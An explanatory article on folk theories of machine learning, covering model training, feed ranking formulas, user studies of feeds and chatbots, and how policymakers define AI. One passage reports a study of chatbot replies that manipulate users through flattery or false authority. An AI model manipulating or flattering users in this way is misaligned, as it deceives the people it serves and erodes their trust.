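# Folk theories of machine learning among policymakers and their effect on AI oversight

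## What folk theories are and how a machine-learning system is made

Folk theories of machine learning are informal explanations of how AI systems learn and why they behave as they do. Both ordinary users and policymakers (the legislators, staff, regulators and other officials who write or apply rules) hold them. An official who has never trained a model may still have to decide what a company must disclose, test or delete, and that decision depends on where the official thinks a system's behaviour comes from.

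An official might believe that a social media feed simply follows instructions in its program code. If that were true, anyone who could read the code could find out why the feed promotes some posts and demotes others, and the obvious rule would be to make the company publish it. X, formerly Twitter, published code for its feed in 2023 and again in 2026. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun called the result a redacted version and said that using it for an audit (an examination of a system against stated criteria by someone other than its operator) was "not really possible at all".

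The official's belief is understandable, since code does help determine the order of posts, but much of that order depends on numbers that no programmer wrote.

### Folk theories, mental models and misconceptions

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) defines folk theories as intuitive, informal explanations, often partial and unspoken, that people use to make sense of a technology and decide what to do with it. "Folk" refers to the kind of explanation, so experts can hold folk theories too. A researcher can know the mathematics of language models and still reason from a slogan like "glorified autocomplete".

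Specialists have ordinary gaps in their understanding too. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) describes how cognitive scientists observed laboratories at work and saw researchers rely on rough gists where their knowledge ran out. Most cognitive scientists who use brain scanners have only a modest grasp of how the signals become a picture. Keil argues that science works anyway because scientists know whom to trust for the parts they don't understand. By that standard, an official's patchy understanding of AI is normal, and it may matter more whether the official can tell which expert to ask.

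A mental model is a person's inner picture of a system, judged by how well it predicts what the system will do. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, add that it must let the person work out what would happen if they changed something. It does not have to match how the system works inside. Their example is a refrigerator, whose controls anyone can learn without knowing the thermodynamic cycle behind them. For a vending machine, "I pay and the thing I chose drops into the tray" is enough. Folk theories are broader and can include, for instance, ideas about what a platform's owners are trying to do.

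Those examples leave out the mechanism, but a belief can also get the mechanism wrong and still lead to good predictions. A refrigerator pumps heat out of its cabinet and releases it into the room. Someone who thinks it manufactures cold and blows it onto the food can still correctly predict that milk will keep longer inside, that turning the dial will change the temperature, and that the food will warm up if the door is left ajar overnight. But on a hot day this person might open the refrigerator to cool the kitchen, which would make the room warmer. At that point the theory is a misconception, a belief about a system that leads to a false prediction of its behaviour.

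Policymakers have to ask how a machine-learning system is made more often than users do. A user mostly wants to know what the feed will show next. A rule changes the system, or the conditions under which a company runs it, so the policymaker who writes it needs to know what effects that change will have. Everyday use may never have tested the policymaker's beliefs about those effects.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

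People are also poor at noticing how little they understand about how things work. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. Waytz (2017) suggests in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth* that most of a hundred people in the street would say they understand how a refrigerator works, but would likely fall silent or stammer if asked to explain the steps.

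*Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the experiment's procedure. Participants first learned a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They used it to rate how well they understood 48 items, including can openers and zippers. For four of the items, they then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

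The ratings fell by about half a standard deviation, according to later researchers who used data from two of the original studies. That is a moderate drop, much less dramatic than Waytz's account of stammering pedestrians. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts (capital cities), stories (film plots) or procedures (cooking pasta). Keil reports that when people are asked about cylinder locks, flush toilets and bicycles, they may come up with only one or two correct parts.

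Researchers still dispute why this happens. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce what it does. In English, "How does this work?" can be a request for either kind of knowledge. Someone who asks it while trying to pair a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio. Another suggestion is that people overrate the knowledge they feel they ought to have. Gaviria and Corredor had found support for this in earlier work, but in their 2024 experiment, with 255 students and topics from national history, the social desirability of the knowledge had no direct effect.

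Their review reports that researchers have also reproduced the illusion with the consequences of policy proposals. It also reports that graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field of study, but not everyday topics such as WiFi. This second finding suggests, but does not show, that a legislator with years on a technology committee could be more prone to the illusion than a newcomer.

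### How developers train a model

A large language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, can contain hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Together with the input, the weights determine the output. Before training, they are close to random and the output is gibberish.

Developers start with data, a very large body of text and increasingly of images and other material. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The developers also need a training objective, a single number for the training process to push down. For each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the penalty is

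penalty = −log(probability assigned to the token that actually came next).

If the model gave the real next token a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.61 (using natural logarithms). At 0.5 it would be about 0.69, and at 1 it would be zero. The training program calculates which small change to each weight would lower the penalty, and makes those changes. It then repeats the process on more text a huge number of times.

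Engineers call this stage pretraining. According to Lin, it produces an approximation of how language continues given what came before, rather than a table of canned completions. Nobody writes a rule for how to answer a question about tax or grief. The training program is ordinary code that would look almost the same whether the text came from medical journals or gossip forums, so someone reading it would learn how the model was trained but very little about what the model learned.

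Developers then do post-training, which further adjusts the same weights to shape how the model behaves. In instruction tuning, they train the model on curated pairs of requests and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they collect people's preferences between answers, turn those into a reward signal and adjust the weights towards answers that score higher. Two models with the same pretraining can behave quite differently after this stage. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability increasingly come from work done after the initial training.

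### What a company adds when it deploys the model

Members of the public usually use a deployed system, which combines a model with instructions, tools, stored data, filters and an interface. The company deploying the system writes a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the software places before whatever the user types. It may also add a search function, connections to other software, and filters that block certain requests or answers. If the system has tools, the program around the model can treat part of the model's output as a command, run it and include the result in the next input. This allows the system to query a database or send an email, although the model is still predicting tokens at every step.

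The additions can make a large difference. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected an early code-writing model to public genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions. Language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Because the scores did not all come from the same model, the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. Still, an official who had seen only the lower scores would have badly underestimated what such a system could do.

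Safety measures are spread across the stages as well. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring after release, so that the failure of one does less damage. The answer to a question like "is this model safe?" therefore depends partly on how the model is deployed and monitored, which the question leaves out.

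### From many possible answers to one

The model computes a probability for each possible next token. The user sees only one token at each step, so the system has to pick one. Suppose the text so far is "The committee voted to" and, for simplicity, only three continuations are possible: "approve" at 0.6, "postpone" at 0.3 and "reject" at 0.1.

The software can always choose the most likely option, in which case it will write "approve" every time. Or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, which will produce "reject" in about one run in ten. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. The software raises each one to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales them to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, this means squaring the three probabilities, which become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 after rescaling. The chance of "reject"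 falls from one in ten to about one in fifty without any change to the model.

The system then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process, so one early random choice can change the rest of the answer. Two officials who type the same question may get different answers, both of which are genuine behaviour of the system. A screenshot of a bad answer shows that the system could produce it under those settings, but it is weak evidence of how often the system would do so.

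### Three places where information can sit

A deployed AI system can hold information in three places, so the question "Does the AI remember this?" has no single answer. The first is the weights, which carry a compressed and lossy imprint of the training data and stay fixed while people use the model. The second is the current conversation, including anything the software has added to it. This works as short-term memory, limited by how much text the model can take in at once. The third is everything outside the model, including logs, user profiles, documents and databases, from which the software fetches material to add to the input. Lin places many of the privacy and governance risks in this third group.

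Suppose a city's benefits chatbot quotes last year's allowance. The old figure may come from a city database that nobody updated, in which case a clerk can fix it in a minute. It may come from the conversation, because the resident pasted in an old letter, and the resident can start again with the right one. Or it may come from the model's weights, because the training data contained last year's leaflets. The city would need further training to change the figure in the weights, or it could supply the current figure from a database and check that the model uses it.

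Information can also move between these places. A chatbot doesn't ordinarily change its weights during a conversation, so the belief that it learns from users as they talk to it is usually wrong. But the company may keep the log and use it to train a later model.

### How a feed ranks two posts

A recommender system is software that scores items such as posts or videos for each user and shows the highest-scoring ones. X describes its own feed in these terms: a model predicts how likely the viewer is to engage with each post in various ways, and the final score is a weighted combination of the predictions. In its simplest form,

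score = sum over all actions of (coefficient for the action × predicted probability that this viewer takes it).

Unfortunately, people usually call the coefficients "weights" too. Training sets the weights inside the model, but staff choose the coefficients and put them in a settings file.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that works through the code X published in August 2026, counts about sixty actions. A like has a coefficient of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234. The example below applies these three coefficients to two posts, using invented probabilities for one viewer. Post A is a photograph of a dog, and post B is a provocative remark about parking.

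| Action | Coefficient | A: probability | A: contribution | B: probability | B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.08 | 0.400 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.023 | 0.0005 | −0.117 |
| **Score** | | | **0.127** | | **0.303** |

The parking remark wins, although the viewer is five times as likely to like the dog. If staff cut the reply coefficient from 5 to 1, the scores become 0.087 and −0.017 and the dog wins, with no retraining. Now restore the coefficient and take a second viewer, identical except that the model puts the chance of a report on post B at 0.002. For that person post B scores −0.048 and drops below the dog. (X's real system makes further adjustments after the sum, such as multiplying the score of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75.)

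The coefficients in published code therefore show what the company has chosen to favour, though the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* noted that platforms change them often. The code alone doesn't reveal the probabilities, because they depend on the trained model and on each viewer's history. NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* pointed out that the 2023 release left out the model weights and the data.

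Readers can also misread the part that is public. The published formula multiplies its coefficients by predicted probabilities and contains no count of likes or reports. Reports are rare, so their coefficient has to be large to have any effect. It is 234, compared with 0.5 for likes, and a claim went around that one report therefore cancels 468 likes. Someone who believed this would expect a single hostile report to wipe out the benefit of 468 likes for every viewer, but the formula subtracts no fixed amount for that report. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* allows that coordinated reports could still affect later training or moderation.

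## How users explain feeds and chatbots, and how accurate they are

The claim about 468 likes came from misreading a published formula. Most users of a feed have no such formula to consult, so they work out for themselves why they see some posts and miss others.

### Ten theories about Facebook

In *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues (2016) interviewed 40 Facebook users in a laboratory about how the site chose the posts in their feeds. Fewer than half knew that an algorithm chose them. *Reasoning about Invisible Algorithms in the News Feed* (Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, 2015) had already described such unawareness as common. The researchers in the 2016 study then showed participants FeedVis, a tool they had built that displayed each person's feed beside everything their friends had posted, so participants could see what Facebook had left out. It also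 showed how often each friend's posts appeared in the feed.

Quartz's *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious* lists the participants' ten theories, with quotations. Some thought the feed depended on the user's own behaviour, either because people see more of the friends they interact with or because of their settings and the posts they have hidden. Another theory was that stories with many likes and comments go out to more people. Others thought the type of post mattered, with plain text reaching more people than photographs, and original pictures more than shared ones. Others thought Facebook favoured certain friends, such as new friends, people from the same groups, or whoever posts most. One participant guessed that Facebook sent out a fifth of a friend's posts, perhaps at random. Some described something closer to an all-seeing eye, too powerful and perceptive for anyone to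 understand.

The study collected these theories without judging whether they were correct. They can be partly checked against *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (Tas and Chiraphadhanakul, 2015), in which Facebook staff listed likes, clicks, comments and shares among the main factors in the ranking. This list supports the theories about interaction and popularity but doesn't show how much either one counts.

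Other popular theories have been less accurate. From late 2017 a message circulated claiming that Facebook now showed people posts from only 25 or 26 friends, and that a comment from a friend would "bypass the system". The company denied it in *No, Your News Feed Is Not Limited to Posts From 26 Friends* (2019). But the false theory may well have seemed true to anyone who posted the message. If comments count in the ranking, friends who commented would probably have seen more of that person's posts afterwards.

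Eslami and colleagues found that people who saw FeedVis's visible hints about the filtering could quickly develop theories of how it worked, and made plans based on those theories. This finding does not show how accurate the theories were. When the researchers asked how they would take control of their feeds, participants used only two of the ten theories, the ones about interaction and settings, which both leave the user something to do. Eight of the 40 participants could not think of any way to take control. One participant said of Facebook, "If they told me what to do, I would do it!"

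A wrong theory can be more useful to the person who holds it than a right one. In a 1986 study of home thermostats, described in Quartz, Willett Kempton of Michigan State University found that some people treated the thermostat as a valve, which they opened further when they wanted more heat. Others treated it as a switch that turns the heating on and off to hold a set temperature, which is closer to the truth. In some cases, the people who treated it as a valve used less energy. Kempton warned that a good theory for designing thermostats may not be a good one for using them. A good theory for using them may also be a poor one for designing them, and an official who writes a rule for thermostats is in the designer's position.

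### How theories form and go out of date

DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018), in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, studied where users' folk theories come from. They interviewed 28 people about the platform each posted to most, which was Facebook for twelve, Instagram for ten and Twitter for six. The interviewer listed every factor the participant said might affect who saw a post. Each factor went on an index card, and the participant arranged the cards to show how the platform worked. Most made a ranked list or a crude flowchart. The interviewer asked about the reasoning and the source behind each card, then added cards with factors from earlier research, such as celebrity status or time of posting, and asked for a new arrangement. When participants asked if they were right, the interviewers said they did not know.

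Participants based their theories on sources inside the platform, such as their own experiments, and outside it, such as the news. Most theories combined several sources. Some participants gave up or rebuilt a theory much more readily than others. DeVito and colleagues treated a theory as good enough if it helped the person reach their goals, so these interviews also don't show whether the theories were accurate.

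A folk theory that works can also stop working when the platform changes. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, describes an imaginary user who is closeted, has an intolerant family, and relies on the local queer community on Facebook. She decides that Facebook matches the meaning of a post to people's interests, so she adds tags and keywords to her queer posts that should keep them away from her relatives. This works for a month, until Facebook changes something.

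DeVito followed 25 LGBTQ+ users for seven weeks, using prompts and follow-up interviews, to see how people cope when a platform changes. None of them used social media professionally, but they had more to lose than most users if a post reached the wrong audience, so they had more reason to notice a change. How they adapted depended partly on how sophisticated their theories already were, and partly on how they felt about the platform and the particular change.

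DeVito counted any difference the user perceived as a change, whether or not the company had altered anything. This was sensible for a study of how people adapt, since users act on what they think has happened. It also means that a person can abandon a correct theory because of a change that never took place, for example after seeing a run of unusual posts from friends.

### Who thinks they are in control

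The interviews above involved a few dozen people each. Larger studies exist, but they collect less detail from each participant. In *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) gathered metaphors for the Facebook and Twitter feeds in three studies with 3,375, 1,547 and 1,597 participants, and used statistics to group the metaphors into underlying theories. Metaphors reveal more about people's attitudes than about what they think the software does.

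*What is an algorithm?* reports a survey of 2,117 social media users in Germany and the United States, who wrote in their own words what they associated with algorithms. People in both countries generally understood that algorithms work automatically, but they did not describe themselves as taking an active part. The Americans used even more passive language than the Germans.

Interviews with Instagram users give nearly the opposite impression. *Now my Algorithm is Perfect* (Prenga, Horneber and Brechtelsbauer, 2025) found users who thought they controlled the algorithm through their own actions but were much less aware of how much it influenced what they did. *User Folk Theories of Instagram's Algorithm* (Prenga and Horneber, 2025), based on 20 further interviews, again found the belief in control, along with a belief that algorithms shape people's opinions and behaviour. Some users also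 thought a person's feed shows who that person is.

The difference may come from the question. Someone asked to define an algorithm will probably describe a machine that does things, while someone talking about their own Instagram feed will remember liking a few videos on one topic and then seeing little else for a week. Both groups are partly right, going by how X describes its ranking. Users can change the predicted probabilities by liking and hiding posts, but not the coefficients that staff have chosen.

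### Predicting 25 ranking algorithms

None of these studies could score accuracy, because researchers outside the company rarely know how the real feed would order two given posts. Popowski and colleagues avoided this problem by setting up 25 ranking algorithms themselves and assigning each of 1,250 American participants to one of them, about 50 per algorithm.

Each participant first saw a feed of political posts from Twitter/X, with their likes, replies, retweets, views and dates. The algorithm had scored the posts at the top very high and those at the bottom very low, but nobody explained the algorithm to participants. They then practised on pairs of posts, guessing which one the algorithm would rank higher and learning after each guess whether they were right. In the final round they got no feedback. Random guessing would give a score of 50%.

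The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that people would predict an algorithm's behavior well only if the algorithm met three conditions, each corresponding to a step in building a mental model. A person has to notice what the algorithm responds to, combine those observations into one idea, and apply the idea to a new case.

An algorithm is *available* if the concept behind it comes readily to mind. Ranking by likes is an example, since likes appear on every post and people expect them to matter. One of the test algorithms ranked posts by the share of their punctuation marks that were commas. Commas are visible too, but hardly anyone would think to consider them.

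A feed algorithm is *compact* if people can understand its behaviour as a single idea. That idea can combine several measurements, as "engagement" combines likes, views and retweets. To break this condition, the researchers ranked posts by (likes − 20 × retweets) ÷ views. Suppose one post has 900 likes, 30 retweets and 10,000 views, and another has 300 likes, 5 retweets and 4,000 views. The first scores 0.03 and the second 0.05, so the second ranks higher despite having a third of the likes. Users can see every number in the formula, but the result doesn't match any everyday idea.

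Finally, it is *aligned* if the person and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way. (In writing about AI, "aligned" more commonly means that a system shares human values, which is a separate matter.) People can easily disagree about which of two posts is more caring, but hardly about which is more recent. The test algorithm for caring also used a language model that was only moderately good at judging it, so participants who had correctly guessed "caring" could still expect to disagree with many of its rankings.

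| What the algorithm puts first | What computes the score | Condition it fails | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likes | A simple count | None | At least 79.6% |
| Best writing | A large language model | None | At least 79.6% |
| Highest share of commas | A simple count | Available | At most 61.6% |
| Highest value of the likes, retweets and views formula | Simple arithmetic | Compact | At most 61.6% |
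| Most likes, with random noise added | A count plus noise | Aligned | At most 61.6% |

Five of the 25 algorithms met all three conditions, and participants predicted them correctly 85% of the time on average. The average for the other twenty was 54%, hardly better than a coin flip. Participants were right 79.6% of the time on the hardest of the five to predict, compared with 61.6% on the easiest of the twenty. In the statistical analysis, meeting only one or two of the conditions made no detectable difference.

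Some of the five used very complex software. One ranked posts by number of likes and another by time of posting. A third ranked them by severe toxicity, using a deep-learning system that real platforms have used for content moderation. The other two used GPT-4o, a large language model, to rate either how well a post was written or how far it presented itself as factual. Nobody can follow the arithmetic inside such a model, but participants didn't need to in order to predict its rankings. People already have an idea of bad writing, and their judgments mostly match the model's ratings even though the model produces them in a completely different way. Participants did badly at predicting a ranking by number of first-person pronouns, even though it takes only a few lines of code.

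A feed may not have to be simple for people to understand what it will do. A chronological feed, which some laws require platforms to offer, is predictable. A feed that puts well-written posts first would be too, even if the model ranking the posts had billions of parameters.

Most of the difficulty was in working out the algorithm's rule. Only 133 of the 1,250 participants described it completely or nearly so, and 125 of them had one of the five algorithms that met every condition. Participants whose description matched the rule completely predicted 97.5% of pairs correctly. Those who missed the rule tended to assume a familiar one. When the algorithm ignored engagement, 44% of participants still believed that engagement played a part.

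More than 50 participants described adding factors to a simple theory when practice questions contradicted it. A theory about dates, for example, grew to include replies and retweets, and then politics. Participants rarely worked out how the factors combined. Such a theory is hard to use, and it is hard to refute because some combination of its factors will fit almost any result. Popowski and colleagues think this can make people overconfident.

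Some participants made very accurate predictions with wrong theories. One woman put whichever post had fewer words on top and got 87% right, although her feed used the formula with likes, retweets and views. Participants whose feed ranked posts only by likes often believed that replies or retweets counted. This mistake didn't lower their accuracy, because likes, replies and retweets all put the experiment's posts in the same order.

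Misunderstanding how a feed ranks posts could lead an official to order a change that has no effect. Suppose a feed ranks posts by likes, and posts with more likes also tend to get more retweets. A regulator who believed that retweets drove the ranking might order the company to leave them out, expecting different posts to rise to the top. The feed would stay the same, because retweets had never affected the ranking.

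The split between 85% and 54% is probably sharper than it would be in everyday use. The researchers chose algorithms that they themselves judged to clearly meet or clearly fail each condition. Some were contrived, such as one that ranked posts by the proportion of odd digits in their engagement numbers. All the posts were political, each participant had one session of about twenty minutes, and the algorithms neither changed nor adapted to the user.

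Platforms' own rankings usually combine many signals, so Popowski and colleagues expect them to be harder to predict. The formula X published for its feed adds up about sixty kinds of action, which seems far from compact. On their account, even someone who had read the formula would have trouble saying which of two posts would rank higher. The researchers also cite earlier work in which showing people how a model worked made them worse at predicting its output, because the explanation had too many parts to keep in mind.

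### What people think a chatbot is doing

For chatbots, researchers have mostly asked people what they believe instead of testing their predictions. *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) analysed focus groups in which lay people discussed how chatbots work. Participants had theories about where a chatbot gets its knowledge, what it is like, and what they could expect from it. They formed these theories by trying chatbots out, comparing them to familiar objects, and interpreting terms they had heard, such as "machine learning". The everyday sense of "learning" could mislead someone into expecting a chatbot to remember a correction a week later.

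In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults and released the full data. The blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalyses it. One question asked what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt. The largest group, 45%, said it was looking up the exact answer in a database. Another 28% chose the correct answer, that it was guessing which words should come next from patterns it had learned. A further 21% thought it was following a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background was writing each reply.

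Using chatbots did not seem to help. Among regular users, 27% gave the correct answer and 44% chose the database. One possible reason is that the two theories usually lead to the same expectation. A lookup and a prediction will both give Paris as the capital of France, for example. The expectations differ for an obscure question, where a database would return nothing and a language model may produce something plausible and false. Only about half of respondents knew that AI systems can make things up in this way, including 49% of users and 52% of non-users.

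People did somewhat better on how the systems learn to write. Thirty-nine percent chose the correct answer, that the systems read huge amounts of text. A third said that programmers had written rules for how to write, and 23% said that people had typed in answers to millions of questions. On this question, graduates and frequent users were more likely to be right, and older respondents were more likely to choose the answer about programmers.

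The database belief is also less wrong than the survey's scoring implies. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), an interview study of women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, found that participants often assumed the system searched databases or rephrased online sources. According to the study, a chatbot with a search tool does retrieve material. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle with explanatory cards for teaching people about AI, also distinguishes the model from the search software around it. According to one card, what the model writes need not match what the search found. So a person who chose "database" may have been describing the whole system they use every day, including its search tool, and been wrong mainly about the word "exact".

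Correct beliefs are also hard to keep, because what a user learns about one chatbot may be false of another. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined logs of programming conversations and inferred eight kinds of misconception from what people typed. It notes that one chatbot may be able to read an employer's internal documents but not the internet, while another can open files on the user's own computer. The two may look almost identical, so users have to revise their theories as they move between systems, much as DeVito's participants did when a platform changed.

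### Does the database theory make people trust chatbots?

*How do people think AI works?* suggests that people who believe a chatbot looks up answers in a database will place unwarranted trust in those answers, but polls on trust don't fit this neatly. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 76% of Americans thought they could trust information from AI hardly ever or only some of the time, while 21% trusted it most or almost all of the time. If the figures from both surveys held for the same population, fewer than half of the 45% who believe in the database could be among that 21%. The rest would have to believe that chatbots look up answers in a source they don't much trust, which is how people see many websites.

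British figures look different at first. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. Between 63% and 70% trusted the accuracy of chatbots at least somewhat on public services, elections, climate change, health and legal matters, but only 38% did on personal relationships. Some of the gap is probably due to wording, since a person who trusts AI "some of the time" in one poll might well trust it "somewhat" in the other. The sample also leaned towards chatbot users. About 93% had tried one, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite. The survey did not cover how people thought chatbots worked, so testing whether those beliefs are linked to trust would require asking the same people about both.

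The same problem arises with confidence. In April 2025, 12% of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2025) that they knew a great deal about AI, and another 35% said they knew a good amount. The total, 47%, is well above the 28% who could later say what a chatbot is doing when it answers. This gap is consistent with the illusion of explanatory depth. But knowing about AI could also mean knowing which products exist and what they are good for, and 86% of the Searchlight respondents knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text.

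Some people explain a chatbot's behavior by attributing intentions to it. Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* reports that, in a September 2025 poll of 353 American adults, 37% thought their main AI assistant probably or definitely had intentions, 47% thought it did not, and 16% were unsure. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly seven points, so the poll can't firmly establish which view is more common. These views may also not be very stable. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that presenting chatbots as companions changed which mental capacities people saw in them.

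Beliefs about causes also affect whom people blame. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants eleven scenarios, each with a neutral chatbot reply and a manipulative one. Participants readily objected to replies that invaded their privacy or claimed false authority, but they often missed flattery or took it for normal chatbot behavior. When asked who was responsible for the manipulation, some blamed the company and its developers, some the model itself, and some the user, and they often thought several shared the blame. Legislators face the same choice when they decide who should be liable.

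### What these samples leave open about officials

None of these researchers set out to study officials. DeVito and colleagues recruited people aged 19 to 25 from around one Midwestern university, and Popowski and colleagues used two crowdsourcing platforms. The Searchlight survey's national sample of 2,301 adults might include a legislator or two by chance, but that is too few to infer that 45% of legislators think a chatbot looks up its answers.

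It isn't clear whether officials would do better or worse than the average respondent. They are more likely to have a degree, and graduates did better on how AI systems learn. But many legislators are older than the average respondent, and older people more often said that programmers had written the rules. Officials can call on expert staff, but they also hear from companies with an interest in what they believe. DeVito and colleagues found that users build theories from whatever sources they can find. If officials do the same, their different sources could lead them to different theories and different mistakes.

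The experiments also tested how well participants could predict a feed whose algorithm stayed the same, whereas a rule may force the algorithm to change. Popowski and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to spotting errors, which often requires some understanding of how the algorithm works internally. A participant who could almost always tell which post a toxicity ranking would put first might still not know which harmless posts it would wrongly score as toxic.

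## What legislators and officials have said they believe about AI

Researchers usually study officials' beliefs about AI indirectly, by reading policy documents and hearing transcripts and by asking officials in short surveys how well informed they feel. This gives a fair picture of what officials write and say, which may differ from what they would predict if shown a system and asked what it would do next.

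### How policy documents define AI

*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) compares AI researchers' definitions of AI with those in policy documents, using a scheme from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. Human-like definitions compare the system with people. The Alan Turing Institute, for example, describes AI as making computers do things that require intelligence when humans do them. Ideal definitions describe a system that does a specified task well, by any method. The European Commission, for example, refers to systems that analyse their environment and take actions to achieve specific goals.

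In 40 English-language policy documents from 2017 to 2019, Krafft and colleagues found that 57% of the definitions of AI described human-like thinking or behavior. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it. Krafft and colleagues also surveyed 98 AI researchers in 2019. Of the 18 who chose to write their own definition, 13 (72%) described ideal rather than human-like thinking or behavior.

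The gap between the two groups is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Eighteen people is a very small sample, and the two coders who classified their definitions initially agreed on only 56% of them. In a second survey, 86 researchers chose between four ready-made definitions, and 65% preferred an ideal one, so about a third of them also preferred to define AI by comparison with people.

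To check their own judgment, Krafft and colleagues counted how many definitions contained the word "human". It appeared in 28% of the researchers' definitions and 62% of those in the documents. The check is crude, because it would put even the definition they recommend in the human-like group. That definition comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and they recommend it because it describes what systems do, which is make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives".

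It is also unclear whose beliefs the documents express. Krafft and colleagues used documents because policymakers are harder to reach than researchers, and they argue that policymakers both write and consult such texts. But companies and campaign groups wrote some of them. Of the paper's four example definitions, the one about imitating human thought comes from the telephone company Deutsche Telekom, while the European Commission's compares AI to an ideal rather than to humans. The 57% is therefore a share of the definitions in these documents, and the share of policymakers who think of AI this way could be higher or lower.

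Defining AI by comparison with humans does not necessarily involve a misconception. A House of Commons committee, for example, defined AI as a set of statistical tools and algorithms that simulate elements of human behaviour such as learning and classification. Someone could write that definition and still predict accurately how any particular system will behave. Problems are more likely to arise when an official has to decide which systems a rule covers.

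### Licence-plate readers in Seattle

In 2017 Seattle adopted a surveillance technology ordinance with procedures for describing each tool in detail. In *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2019) found notable cases in which government employees did not recognise that the tools relied on algorithms or machine learning. Krafft and colleagues name two of these tools, licence-plate readers and booking-photo comparison software. The readers use optical character recognition to turn a photograph of a plate into text. The comparison software uses facial recognition to compare a picture with photographs of people the police have arrested.

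In the survey of 98 AI researchers, 80% agreed at least somewhat that licence-plate readers were an AI technology, and 74% agreed about the photo software. If a city ordered its departments to list every AI system they used, an employee could leave out both tools in good faith, and the council would believe its inventory was complete. The order could avoid this problem by naming the technologies it covered, but it would need updating when new ones were invented. Asking specialists would not settle every case, since only 60% of the researchers thought that a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, counted as AI.

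Krafft and colleagues argued that definitions of AI as human-like apply best to "hypothetical" future technologies, so policymakers who use them may neglect systems that already affect people. Their research dates from 2019, when "hypothetical" was a reasonable description of human-like AI. Of the researchers they surveyed, 42% thought that threats to humanity's existence were a relevant issue for AI research, compared with 83% for oppression and discrimination.

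Human-like AI is no longer purely hypothetical for legislators, whose thinking about it now partly concerns software used in their own workplaces. Lawmakers and staff across the US Congress use AI to write speeches, sort letters from constituents and draft amendments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In February 2026 a British government minister, Lord Leong, told the House of Lords that some experts believe AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). By July more than 125 UK lawmakers were backing a campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, Fortune (2026) reported.

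The other half of the worry has held up better. A definition of AI based on human likeness can miss systems that don't resemble a person, such as licence-plate readers, just as it could in 2019.

### Two hearings in the European Parliament

In *Navigating the AI frontier*, Chiappetta (2023) analysed the transcripts of two hearings of the European Parliament's special committee on AI, one on data strategy and one on bias. Both took place in autumn 2021, and the committee held 30 hearings in total between 2020 and 2022. Twenty-four members of the European Parliament (MEPs) took part in the two hearings, and the transcripts contain 42 statements by MEPs.

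The legislator Miapetra Kumpula-Natri said that "if AI algorithms are the engine, the data is the fuel", and that the finest engine is useless without it. Chiappetta objects that this reduces people to inputs and hides the harm that careless data collection can do. The comparison is also misleading about how training works, because training data shapes what a model does, while fuel has no influence on where a car goes. Someone reasoning from the comparison would expect bad data to make a system perform poorly, and might be surprised by a hiring system that ran smoothly and rejected qualified women.

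Still, Kumpula-Natri was talking about the importance of data and of regulating it, and the comparison works well enough for that. She could have used it without believing everything it implies.

Kosma Złotowski asked whether a decision could still be discriminatory if an AI system had based it on objective and well-structured data. It could, because well-structured data can accurately record unfair decisions. Suppose an employer has complete and accurate records of twenty years of hiring, during which managers regularly chose men over equally qualified women. A model that learns to imitate those decisions will tend to learn the same preference.

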